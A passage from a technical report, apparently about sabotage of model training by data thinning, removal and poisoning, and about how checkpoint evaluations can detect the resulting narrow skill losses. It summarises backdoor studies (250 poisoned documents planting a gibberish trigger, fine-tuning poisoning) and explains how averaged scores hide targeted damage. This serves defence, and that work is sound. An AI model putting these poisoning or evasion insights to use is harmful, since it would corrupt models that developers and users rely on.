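Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to the model's limited capacity. Suppose that a model can store $M$ bits and training uses each bit where it reduces the loss most. Other researchers' experiments suggest that a model stores about two bits per parameter.

Each additional bit stored about the web text lowers the loss on it, but by less than the previous bit did. If that loss falls with capacity $M$ as $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, one more bit lowers it by about $\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. Web text makes up a fraction $1-r$ of the mixture, where $r$ is the biographies' share, so the overall loss falls by about $(1-r)\,\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$.

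A bit spent on a biography pays off only when that fact comes up. If each fact comes up with probability $p$ within the biographies, the gain is $rp$. The model should therefore start to learn the biographies when

$$r p > (1-r)\,\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}.$$

All the biographies are equally common, so each bit of capacity is equally useful whichever one it helps store. If one is worth storing, so are the rest, which is why the best use of capacity can jump from storing none of them to storing nearly all. Below the threshold, the model does better by using that capacity to improve its predictions of web text slightly, however often it has seen the biographies.

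The frequency of a single fact in the whole mixture is $f = rp$. When $r$ is small, the threshold for learning it is

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}},$$

so larger models can learn rarer facts. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on a mixture in which biographies had a share of 1% and some were far more common than others. The threshold fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152. The theory had predicted 1.283, from the way the loss on web text fell with size. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

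The same pattern appears in real models. Gu and colleagues used page views of Wikipedia articles as a crude proxy for how often facts appear in training data. They found that larger Llama, Qwen and Gemma models answered questions about less popular subjects. The minimum popularity at which a model could answer again followed a rough power law in model size, though the slope differed between model families.

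#### When a small shift matters

A small drop in how often a model sees each fact can wipe out nearly all of its recall. Gu and colleagues randomly removed some of the 1.28 million biographies but kept the biographies' share of the tokens fixed, so each remaining one appeared more often. With 56.25% of them left, the 410-million-parameter model reached a recall of 39.8%. With 62.5% left, the model saw each biography only 10% less often, but recall was close to zero.

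A modest shift in the data mixture can therefore do great harm or none, depending on how far the facts were above their threshold frequencies beforehand. If someone cuts a source by half, a fact that appeared at three times its threshold frequency stays above the threshold, but one that appeared at one and a half times falls below it and is lost.

Real subjects are less uniform than invented biographies. Chemistry, for example, ranges from facts in every school textbook to facts in only a handful of papers. Gu and colleagues expect a mixed body of text to show no sharp jump, because each piece of knowledge has its own threshold. Thinning the data should therefore remove the rarest knowledge first and gradually lower the score on a broad test. The score on a test of well-known facts might not change at all.

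Skills that involve a procedure can have thresholds too. The team added exercises on finding the slope of a line through two points to a collection of mathematical text. Small models again went from failing to succeeding as the exercises' share of the data rose through a narrow range. The models had seen fewer than 5% of the possible exercises, so they were computing answers and not just remembering them. These procedures are very simple, and the result may not apply to skills such as proving theorems or debugging software.

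### Replacing true statements with false ones

Corrupting a much smaller share of the data can be enough if the target is narrow. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors, yet the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on public benchmarks for medical language models.

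According to the supplement to Alber and colleagues' study, the models had either 1.3 billion parameters and 31.4 billion training tokens, or 4 billion parameters and 104.7 billion training tokens. About a million tokens make up 0.001% of the larger training set. To judge harm, reviewers read hundreds of passages that the models had written about medical concepts. The medical benchmarks consisted of five sets of exam and research questions, with almost 6,500 questions in all.

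The benchmarks can miss the damage because the false text concerned selected medical concepts, while the questions range over the whole of medicine. One benchmark covers more than 2,000 topics. Only a few questions are likely to involve a corrupted concept, and a multiple-choice question may not reveal an error that appears when the model writes freely. The models kept their medical skill as the benchmarks measure it, but they became unreliable on particular points. This is less damaging than making a model bad at medicine, but it is enough to hurt a patient.

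#### The share of false statements about a fact

Corrupted data can be a tiny share of all training tokens but a large share of the training text about one fact. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the second share directly in *Layer of Truth*. They further trained finished models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters only on statements about 52 items, such as the atomic number of gold. Some statements were true, and the others gave a fixed wrong answer.

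When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the wrong answer in 5–9% of cases. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. The models switched from one answer to the other without becoming noticeably more undecided. These switches were sudden, with answers staying the same over long stretches of checkpoints and then flipping rapidly. Commonsense reasoning also got worse, but results on alignment tests stayed largely the same.

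This training data is far more concentrated than any real training mixture, so the percentages should not be applied to a full run. They do suggest that a minority of false examples has limited effect as long as the model keeps training on true ones.

*Deep Ignorance* reports a similar result, which at least shows that corruption is less reliable than it may seem. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false biology to the midtraining data of their filtered models, hoping to suppress the knowledge further. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on these documents often raised scores on the biology test. The team suspects that the false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that the scattered errors did not give them a coherent false belief.

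#### Poisoning by count

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 250-document figure that Banerjee and Aarne cite. The researchers trained 72 models on up to about 260 billion tokens, with planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To create this backdoor, 250 documents were enough at every model size and 100 were not, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

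The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor may stay constant as training runs grow, but the number needed to damage a skill probably does not. Clean training data contain nothing about a backdoor's trigger phrase, so they don't contradict the planted lesson. A false chemistry lesson competes with every sound chemistry text in the mixture, and a larger run normally contains more of those. Even a backdoor can fade. In a related experiment, a planted habit of switching from English to German weakened as training continued on clean text.

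False claims about an obscure subject may fall somewhere in between, because the training data contain few true documents about that subject. I know of no experiment that shows where they fall.

 

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, used no trigger phrase, but they poisoned fine-tuning (training on example answers) instead of pretraining. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and tested 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The poisoned examples taught the model to insert chosen content, such as a particular year or country, into its answers on one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title.

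In their worst configurations, 11 of the 12 models included the planted content more than 70% of the time. The average across all configurations was 38.8%. The content also appeared in about 0.5% of answers on other tasks. Scores on three general benchmarks, including MMLU, changed by 1.0 point on average and by no more than 3.4. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones.

Ten examples in 1,000 is 1% of the data, a thousand times the share in the medical study, and the models went over the examples up to six times. The experiment also added a habit without removing an ability, since the model could still write a poem. It is still relevant to targeted degradation because training greatly changed behaviour on one task and left the rest, including results on the usual benchmarks, almost unchanged.

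### Junk text and redundant sources

However, there is good evidence that large models are hard to damage with bad data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) started with 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, a huge and largely unfiltered archive of web pages. They added either strings of random letters or extra web pages with the word order scrambled, then trained models of different sizes for many passes over the data.

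The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse whenever its training data included junk. But after a model with 330 million parameters had trained on about 11 billion tokens, most of the mixtures with scrambled pages gave a lower loss than the clean text alone. The exception was the mixture with eight times as much junk as clean text, which was still improving when training stopped. The models learned nothing from random letters, but the larger models were harmed less by them. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle the bad data in parts of the network that do not interfere with the rest.

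This is still consistent with the capacity argument. In the biography experiments, the competing text was good web text, which was useful for a small model to store despite its limited capacity. Random letters contain almost nothing useful to store, and a larger model has more capacity.

Padding a subject with nonsense looks like a poor way to damage a large model. That may not hold for thinning or removal, which take away clean text, because these experiments kept all of it. The models also trained for unusually long relative to the amount of data. For the whole of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that leaving out the filter would help only at around $10^{30}$ computing operations, some 2,000 times as many as in the largest training runs known when they wrote. They also measured average loss on general text, where damage to a small slice hardly shows.

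They also make an exception for false statements that look like good data. They expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads this often enough. At present, models are protected because the web is mostly right. In a brief check, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages bearing on MMLU questions and had a language model judge them. On average, 2.80 pages supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it in medical genetics, compared with 2.67 and 0.17 in college biology and 2.03 and 0.14 in astronomy. In all three subjects, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least twelve to one.

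Redundancy of this kind also limits the effect of removing data. Deleting one source of school physics leaves all the others, and a model can recover much from what remains, as it did from the scraps of medicine and French in unrelated documents. But redundancy protects common knowledge much better than rare knowledge. The synthetic mathematics problems in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment had no such protection because they came from a single source.

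The skills most at risk are thus those that depend on few documents, either because the subject is obscure or because one curated dataset supplies nearly all the relevant text. The percentage of tokens affected is a poor guide to the risk unless the tester also knows roughly how much other text covers the same skill.

### The doses side by side

The experiments measure dose in different units, and several of them planted a behaviour without removing a skill. The table keeps these cases apart.

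| Experiment | Dose | Skill lost or behaviour changed | General scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, removal | 8.42% of pretraining and 9.36% of midtraining documents removed | Biology test down from 36.3% to guessing (cloze), or from 43.0% to 35.4% (multiple choice) | Average of four tests down 0.5 points |
| Rathi and Radford, removal | Tokens labelled medical replaced, 1.8-billion-parameter model | Medical exams near guessing; compute slowdown of 7,000 times | Biology slightly down, other subjects unchanged |
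| Gu and colleagues, thinning | Biographies cut from 45% to 25% of tokens, 70-million-parameter model | Recall down from 58.1% to 0.8% | Can improve: a 410-million-parameter model did about 2 points better without biographies than with a share of 30% |
| Alber and colleagues, corruption | 0.001% of tokens replaced with medical misinformation | More medical errors in free writing; no loss on medical benchmarks | No difference |
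| Churina and colleagues, corruption | Half of the statements about a fact false, in further training | Wrong answer preferred in 27–33% of cases | Commonsense reasoning down, alignment tests largely stable |
| Souly and colleagues, backdoor | 250 documents, 0.00016% of tokens at 13 billion parameters | No skill lost; gibberish after a trigger phrase | Normal without the trigger |
| Sun and colleagues, fine-tuning | 10 poisoned examples added to 1,000 | No skill lost; planted content in up to 91.5% of answers on one task | Moved by 1.0 point on average |
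| Mohri and colleagues, junk | Scrambled pages added to clean text, 330-million-parameter model | None measured | Lower loss than with clean text alone after long training, except at the largest dose |

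## How small a drop a checkpoint evaluation can detect

The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the multiple-choice score from 43.0% to 35.4%. If a team saw those scores on two of its own checkpoints, its ability to tell lost knowledge from chance would depend mostly on how many questions the test has. The minimum detectable drop is the smallest true fall in a score that a test will flag with a given probability and false-alarm rate. A tester can calculate it before running the test.

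### From the number of questions to the minimum drop

Suppose the questions are a random sample of everything someone might ask about a subject, and the model would answer a share $p$ of all those questions correctly. On any particular set of $n$ questions, it will score a little higher or lower. The typical size of that deviation is the standard error,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model with accuracy $p = 0.6$, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.5 points with 1,000. If the errors of two checkpoints are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 6.9 points with 100 questions and 2.2 points with 1,000.

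The tester then needs a threshold for the alarm. When nothing is wrong, the two scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time. But a true drop of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time, because luck makes the measured drop smaller as often as larger. For the test to catch a drop 80% of the time, the drop must exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors. The probability of catching a real drop is the test's power, here 80%. Together these give

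$$\text{minimum detectable drop} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.6$, the smallest detectable drop is about 19 points for 100 questions and 6 points for 1,000. Halving the detectable drop takes four times as many questions. The value 1.96 is for a test that also checks for unusual rises. A tester who cares only about falls can use 1.64 instead, which lowers these drops to about 17 and 5.4 points.

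The biology scores came from the 868 questions left after O'Brien and colleagues set aside those with shortcuts. A drop of 7.6 points would set off the alarm about 90% of the time with that many questions, but only about 20% of the time with 100.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much this assumption can overstate a test's precision. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Accounting for this tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. A mathematics test of 2,500 questions, made by translating 250 problems into several languages, was about as precise as one with 700. A chemistry test made by rewording each of 50 questions ten times would likewise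 be much less precise than one with 500 independent questions.

Reported standard errors are often too small for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines underestimate standard errors by 40 to 60%. The true minimum detectable drop would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the calculated one.

An evaluation can also miss a lost skill if the model's score is already close to chance. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the random seed. On the usual multiple-choice version of MMLU, their final scores averaged 25.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. If one of them had lost all its knowledge of chemistry, its score would have looked the same. In the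 cloze format, where the model does not see the options, the average was 37.5% and had climbed steadily during training. A 13-billion-parameter model began to do well at multiple choice quite suddenly, after about 800 billion tokens. Cloze questions are therefore safer for early checkpoints, at least for models of this size.

### Comparing answers question by question

Two checkpoints of one run usually succeed and fail on many of the same questions. The calculation above ignores this and treats the two scores as if they came from different exams. A paired comparison looks only at the questions where the result changed, which researchers call flips. If a share $f$ of the questions flip and the model is no worse overall, the standard error of the difference is

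$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}.$$

If two checkpoints each had an accuracy of 60% and their answers were independent, they would disagree on 48% of questions, and the formula would give the same result as before. If they disagreed on fewer questions, the minimum detectable drop would be smaller.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, built a test on this principle at Amazon to check whether compressing a finished model to make it cheaper to run had damaged it. Their test, a version of one that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, counts the questions that only the original model got right (losses) and those that only the compressed model got right (gains). If compression did no harm, each of these flips is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Suppose that ten of 100 questions flip. Eight or more losses would occur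 by chance 5.5% of the time, so detecting damage at a 5% false-alarm rate takes at least nine losses, a net fall of eight percentage points. If 100 of 1,000 questions flip, 59 losses against 41 gains are enough, a net fall of 1.8 points.

In one experiment, compression lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. If the scores before and after compression are treated as independent, this drop is only 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant by the usual standard. In the paired comparison, it is 4.2 standard errors. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the test detected a drop of 0.29 points over 20,282 questions.

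The smallest drop a checkpoint evaluation can detect depends largely on how many questions flip between right and wrong when nothing is wrong with the model. Kübler and colleagues found that running the same model twice flipped 1.3% of the results, and changing the hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%, because of rounding errors. Most of the compressed models flipped 3 to 13%. Two checkpoints thousands of steps apart have different weights, so they may well flip more. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found a rule of thumb for such cases, which is that the standard error of a paired comparison is usually close to that of a single model's score. At an accuracy of 60%, that corresponds to flips on about 24% of questions.

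The table gives the minimum detectable drop in percentage points at 60% accuracy, with 5% false alarms and 80% power.

| Questions | Unpaired | Paired, 24% flips | Paired, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.4 | 13.7 | 8.9 |
| 250 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

A team gets this improvement without adding questions to the evaluation. It only has to store the result for each question at each checkpoint, not just the total.

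#### Random answers

Many flips happen because the model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a difficult question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set would have suited one model a little better. Having the model answer each question many times and averaging the scores reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

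In most of the tests that Wang examined, prediction noise was the larger of the two, so averaging helps considerably. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, an unpaired difference must reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging the answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. In Miller's example, with 198 questions and 80% power, answering each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable drop from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

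For multiple-choice questions, the tester can remove prediction noise altogether, with less computation, by using the probability that the model gives to the correct option as the score. Miller advises against the common shortcut of lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer it rates most likely, so even a slight preference makes it always right or always wrong on a question. In one of Miller's examples, this tripled the part of the variance that averaging cannot remove.

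Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions that never flip between right and wrong. They ran a model ten times with some randomness on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. The remaining questions still included 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that one kind of compression caused. Dropping the stable questions is sensible when the damage is mild and changes the results only on borderline questions, but it is risky for targeted degradation because the dropped questions include those the model always got right. A model that has lost a whole subject will fail some of these, and such failures are especially strong evidence because they hardly ever happen by chance.

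### Noise from the training itself

Accuracy can also go up and down because each stretch of training changes the weights a little. The science test whose score ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter run is called ARC-Challenge. Heineman and colleagues studied such movements in 30 benchmarks, using 900,000 benchmark results from models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. They define a test's noise as the standard deviation of its scores $m_1,\dots,m_n$ at the last $n$ checkpoints of a run, divided by their mean $\bar m$:

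$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar m)^2}.$$

Signal is the largest gap between any two models in a group trained with similar computing power, divided by the group's mean score:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{\bar m}.$$

A developer choosing between training recipes should look first at a test's signal-to-noise ratio. Heineman and colleagues found that on tests with a higher ratio, the recipe that won among small models was more likely to win among larger ones too. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well. Noise matters more for spotting damage to a skill, and the table gives it for several tests as a percentage of the score.

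| Test | 1.5B model | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 25.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |

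Mathematics and programming scores are much noisier than general knowledge scores, and these are probably the skills that a state worried about automated AI research would most like to damage. Noise equal to 2.4% of a 60% score is 1.4 points. Comparing two single checkpoints multiplies this by 1.4 for the difference and by 2.8 for the significance threshold and statistical power, so the minimum detectable drop is 5.7 points for a 32-billion-parameter model near the end of training. The figures for smaller models suggest that the minimum would be larger for a weaker model.

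Adding questions to a benchmark helps only up to a point. Heineman and colleagues tested random subsets of several benchmarks and found that all of them improved as questions were added up to about 1,000, but some hardly improved after that. Their largest test, with more than 30,000 questions written by a language model, was noisier than 300 questions from an easy science test. Some changes between checkpoints evidently affect many questions at once. For example, BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that becomes slightly more likely to answer "yes" changes its answers to many of them together.

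To allow for this, let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the movement that all questions share. The standard error of a paired comparison becomes roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n} + 2\tau^2}.$$

If $\tau$ is half a point and 10% of questions flip, a test with 1,000 questions has a minimum detectable drop of 3.4 points instead of 2.8. With 10,000 questions, it is 2.2 points instead of 0.9, and adding more questions cannot bring it below 2.0.

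The test of Kübler and colleagues would give too many false alarms if a team applied it unchanged to checkpoints. The coin-toss argument requires flips to be independent, which is reasonable for one set of weights served in different ways, but not when further training has shifted results across a whole test. Wang saw this problem when comparing training runs that differed only in their seed. More pairs of runs differed significantly than chance allows on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, while fewer did on HellaSwag. The safest alarm threshold is based on the score changes that the team has seen between healthy checkpoints on the same test.

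It is also a mistake to judge a drop only by how much scores usually move between checkpoints. Every checkpoint is tested on the same questions, so those movements don't include data noise, the error that comes from which questions were chosen for the test. A smooth curve can therefore fall by two points because the model got worse at those particular questions, even though its command of the subject as a whole stayed the same.

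Five checkpoints are often too few to measure checkpoint noise accurately. Heineman and colleagues treated the noise over 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model as the true value and checked how close smaller samples came. On most tests, estimates from five checkpoints were within 20% of that value only 40 to 50% of the time. Estimates from twenty checkpoints nearly always were, partly because those checkpoints were two thirds of the same 30. A team that uses only five checkpoints may well set its alarm threshold too tight or too loose.

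The variation among the last checkpoints of a single run also gives a rough idea of how much separate runs differ. In 20 further runs with different seeds or data orders, tests that were noisy from one checkpoint to the next were also noisy from run to run. This helps a developer that can afford only one large run and wants to compare it with a reference run. Madaan and colleagues measured the standard deviation between seeds directly and found 0.2 points on HellaSwag, 1.1 on HumanEval and 2.2 on COPA, which has only 100 questions.

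### Steadier scores

Averaging a score over several checkpoints reduces its noise. If the noise is independent between checkpoints, averaging five of them divides the standard error by $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. Wang tried this on two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using a test of 500 real software problems. The paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with single checkpoints and 3.5 with answers averaged over five, close to the 3.8 expected from a factor of $\sqrt{5}$.

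Heineman and colleagues found smaller gains on a different measure, which was how often the better of two training datasets for small models was also the better one for larger models. Averaging the last few checkpoints of both the small and the larger models raised this rate from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all 30 tests. It also made forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores more accurate on 20 of the 30. In monitoring, averaging delays detection, because a drop that begins at the latest checkpoint appears at only a fifth of its size in an average over five.

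Changing the metric can help more. The tester can measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, instead of marking the model's answer right or wrong. Heineman and colleagues use bits per byte, which is the negative logarithm of that probability divided by the length of the answer in bytes. It is closely related to perplexity and the loss. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio under both metrics for models with about a billion parameters.

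| Test | Right or wrong | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 |
| Average of all 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 |

The gains are largest on tasks that small models almost never solve. A model that solves 1% of competition problems has almost no score to lose, but the probability it assigns to the correct solution still falls when it loses the skill. Madaan and colleagues saw the same pattern across their ten seeds. On HumanEval, the mean score was 7 times its standard deviation when they counted solved problems and 124 times when they used the probability of the correct program.

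Bits per byte measures how well the model predicts a written answer, which isn't always the same as how well it can find one. Long worked solutions also dilute the effect of a lost skill, as in the training loss. Using short answers avoids this dilution. The metric also made forecasts worse for some tests, including the reading test SQuAD, where the error in predicting a larger model's result rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. A team that needs to know what score to expect should check how well the metric forecasts each test. Measuring both bits per byte and accuracy takes little extra compute, and a fall in one without a fall in the other would be worth investigating.

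### How an average hides a narrow loss

Averaging over different tests also reduces noise, which is why developers like to watch a single average score. In the repeated runs from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, averaging cancelled out most of the variation. Single tests had standard deviations of up to 0.9 points, while the average of all ten had a standard deviation of 0.1.

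A real loss in one subject barely changes the average score. If a model's score drops by 20 points in one of MMLU's 57 subjects and stays the same in the other 56, the mean over subjects falls by 20/57, or about 0.35 points. If MMLU is one of 30 tests in a suite, the suite's average falls by about 0.01 points.

The lower noise makes up for part of this dilution. With $T$ equally noisy tests, averaging shrinks a drop in one of them by a factor of $T$, but it shrinks independent noise by only $\sqrt{T}$. Measured in standard errors, the drop is therefore $\sqrt{T}$ times smaller in the average than in the damaged test's own score. MMLU has 57 subjects, so the factor is 7.5. Its 14,042 questions come to 246 per subject on average. Even without pairing, a 20-point drop on 246 questions is 4.5 standard errors, which is easy to detect. In the average over all subjects, the same drop is 0.6 standard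 errors, and chance often produces a difference that large.

In both cases, the team already has the model's answers and only needs to look at the scores by subject. If a suite mixes subjects within one test, the team also needs to label each question with its subject beforehand.

### False alarms across many slices

Testing every slice separately also increases the number of false alarms. If a suite has 200 slices and each test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, a healthy checkpoint will produce about ten alarms, and engineers who have to investigate that many false leads at every checkpoint will soon stop doing so.

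The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 200 slices, each test may raise a false alarm only 0.025% of the time, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.66 standard errors. The chance of any false alarm at a given checkpoint is then at most 5%. The minimum detectable drop grows by a factor of (3.66 + 0.84)/(1.96 + 0.84), or 1.6. In an unpaired comparison at 60% accuracy, it goes from 19 to 31 points for slices of 100 questions and from 6 to 10 points for slices of 1,000. Keeping the original sensitivity would require 2.6 times as many questions in every slice.

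Corrections of this kind can change many conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, reanalyses a public ranking of several models. After correction, a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

A team can do less testing by keeping the loose threshold and retesting only the slices it flags. If the team retests the ten flagged slices, again with a 5% threshold, about 0.5 false alarms should remain on average. The retest has to use new questions, because the old ones would reproduce the same chance errors. A shift shared by the whole test would still show up in the retest, so it is better to confirm the drop on the next checkpoint as well. Requiring a drop to show up in both tests reduces statistical power, since a drop that each test catches 80% of the time is caught by both only 64% of the time.

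Kübler and colleagues compared several ways of combining many tests into one verdict. In their simulations, pooling all the questions worked best when the damage was spread across tests. When only one test was affected, it was better to take the largest drop, measured in standard errors, and simulate how often harmless flips would produce a drop that large among that many tests. Combining the tests' individual probabilities fell in between. The largest-drop test is therefore the natural choice for detecting targeted degradation.

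One compressed Llama model, for example, had an average score only 0.11 points lower, and harmless flips would produce a pooled result like that 21% of the time. But they would produce the model's largest drop in a single test only 1.4% of the time. That drop could be a narrow loss hidden by pooling, or it could be chance. The researchers tried ten variants of this model, and among ten harmless variants a result that rare would occur about one time in eight.

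### When a better suite is worse at finding damage

Developers have good reason to drop noisy tests when comparing training recipes. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the best 16 together had a higher ratio than the full set. Small-model results on these 16 also identified the right training data more often, by 2.6 percentage points. Some of the rejected subjects were flawed tests, since ten of the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios were also among the 20 with errors in at least 5% of their questions. But a team that kept only the best 16 would have no test for the other 41, and a saboteur who knew the list could target one of those.

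The Allen Institute for AI applied this method to Olmo 3, its family of open models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) measured noise over the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and signal across ten models from other developers. They removed BoolQ because models tended to swing between the more common answer and the less common one. They replaced 1,000-question samples with the full tests where available, and let the model make more attempts at each programming problem. These last two changes improve a suite for any purpose.

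The decision to drop CruxEval from the programming average is harder to judge. CruxEval asks a model to predict what a piece of code will output, or which input would produce a given output. Ettinger and colleagues write that it measures "a relevant and unique capability", but they dropped it because it was so noisy. This was probably right for comparing recipes. For detecting damage, though, unique skills most need their own tests, because no other score will fall along with them. Leaving CruxEval out of the average does no harm as long as someone still looks at its score.

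The finished suite has 43 tasks, more than four times as many as for the previous generation, and the team reports averages for groups of similar tests. To form the groups, the team collected 23,000 scores from 70 models and put tests together if they ranked the models in a similar order, then moved a few by hand. The groups therefore show which skills rise and fall together in models that nobody has sabotaged. Sabotaging a single skill would break that pattern, and a group average could hide the drop, to a degree that depends on the group. The average for science questions has five members, two of them medical exams, so a model that lost 20 points on both would lose 8 points in the average. One of the programming tests, a set of LeetCode problems, could hardly reveal a drop at all, since the 32-billion-parameter model solves only 2% of them.

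The team also set aside four tests to check that it had not tuned the model to its own suite. It did not run these on Olmo 3 until the release, so they were a fair check of the final model but could not reveal problems during training.

Choosing tests by signal-to-noise ratio also disfavors tests that every good model passes. As models improve, their scores on an easy test bunch together, so the signal shrinks and the test stops being useful for choosing a recipe. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, the ratio fell from 7.9 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 5.1 for models with 32 billion, but the noise also fell, from 1.3% to 0.4% of the score. With noise of 0.4%, a team could detect a fall of about 1.6% of the score between two checkpoints if checkpoint noise were the only source of variation. A test with a steady score that every healthy model reaches is therefore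 very good for detecting the loss of a basic skill, and keeping it in the suite for that purpose alone takes few resources.

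## Choosing tests that cover the skills at risk

A test with 10,000 arithmetic questions can detect a drop of one or two points in arithmetic, but it won't detect a decline in the model's Portuguese. The team therefore needs a long list of skills to test, preferably drawn up before training starts.

### Listing the slices

Most of the list can come from labels that already accompany the training data, such as the addresses of web pages, the extensions of code files and the subject categories of academic papers. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) used such labels to divide text from 16 sources into 546 domains, including 167 groups of academic papers, 49 groups of Wikipedia articles, 99 websites, 100 Reddit forums and 100 programming languages.

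A developer can sort its own data by source, subject and language in the same way. Formats need a separate list, because the same chemistry may appear as textbook prose, exam questions or typeset formulas, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. For an assistant, formats also include multi-turn conversations and system messages, which are instructions at the start of a conversation that set the assistant's role.

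The team has to ask people which slices matter most, because the labels don't show this. Product staff know what customers rely on, and researchers know which skills they need to build the next model. Security staff can consider which skills a rival would most want to damage. A rival that fears automated AI research, for example, might target writing training code or finding numerical errors. Skills that depend on a few documents or one curated dataset also belong near the top of the list, because they are the easiest to remove.

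Testing every combination of subject, language and format is impractical. Fifty subjects in 20 languages and five formats make 5,000 combinations, which would require 1.25 million questions at 250 each. Testing each subject, language and format separately, and combining them only for the most valuable skills, is more practical. These tests would miss damage confined to, say, Finnish exam questions on geology, but few attackers would want to cause it.

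To find the gaps, the team can make a table with a row for each slice and a column for each test, and enter the number of questions in each cell. An empty row means that no test covers that skill. A row with ten questions is hardly better, because the scores would reveal only a collapse in the skill.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes nine tests the company used while turning SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, into an assistant. They covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, general helpfulness, tool use, multilingual ability, robustness and long documents. The range is sensible, but the programming test covers only Python, so other programming languages go untested. The mathematics test has 30 problems. The team also began training before many of the tests were ready, and the one for long documents arrived a few days before release.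 Teams have good reason to save checkpoints, because they can still run late tests on them.

### What each kind of test can cover

Question benchmarks are the most expensive tests to extend, because someone has to write and check every question. Other tests cover more skills for less money, but their results are harder to interpret.

#### Held-out loss for each domain

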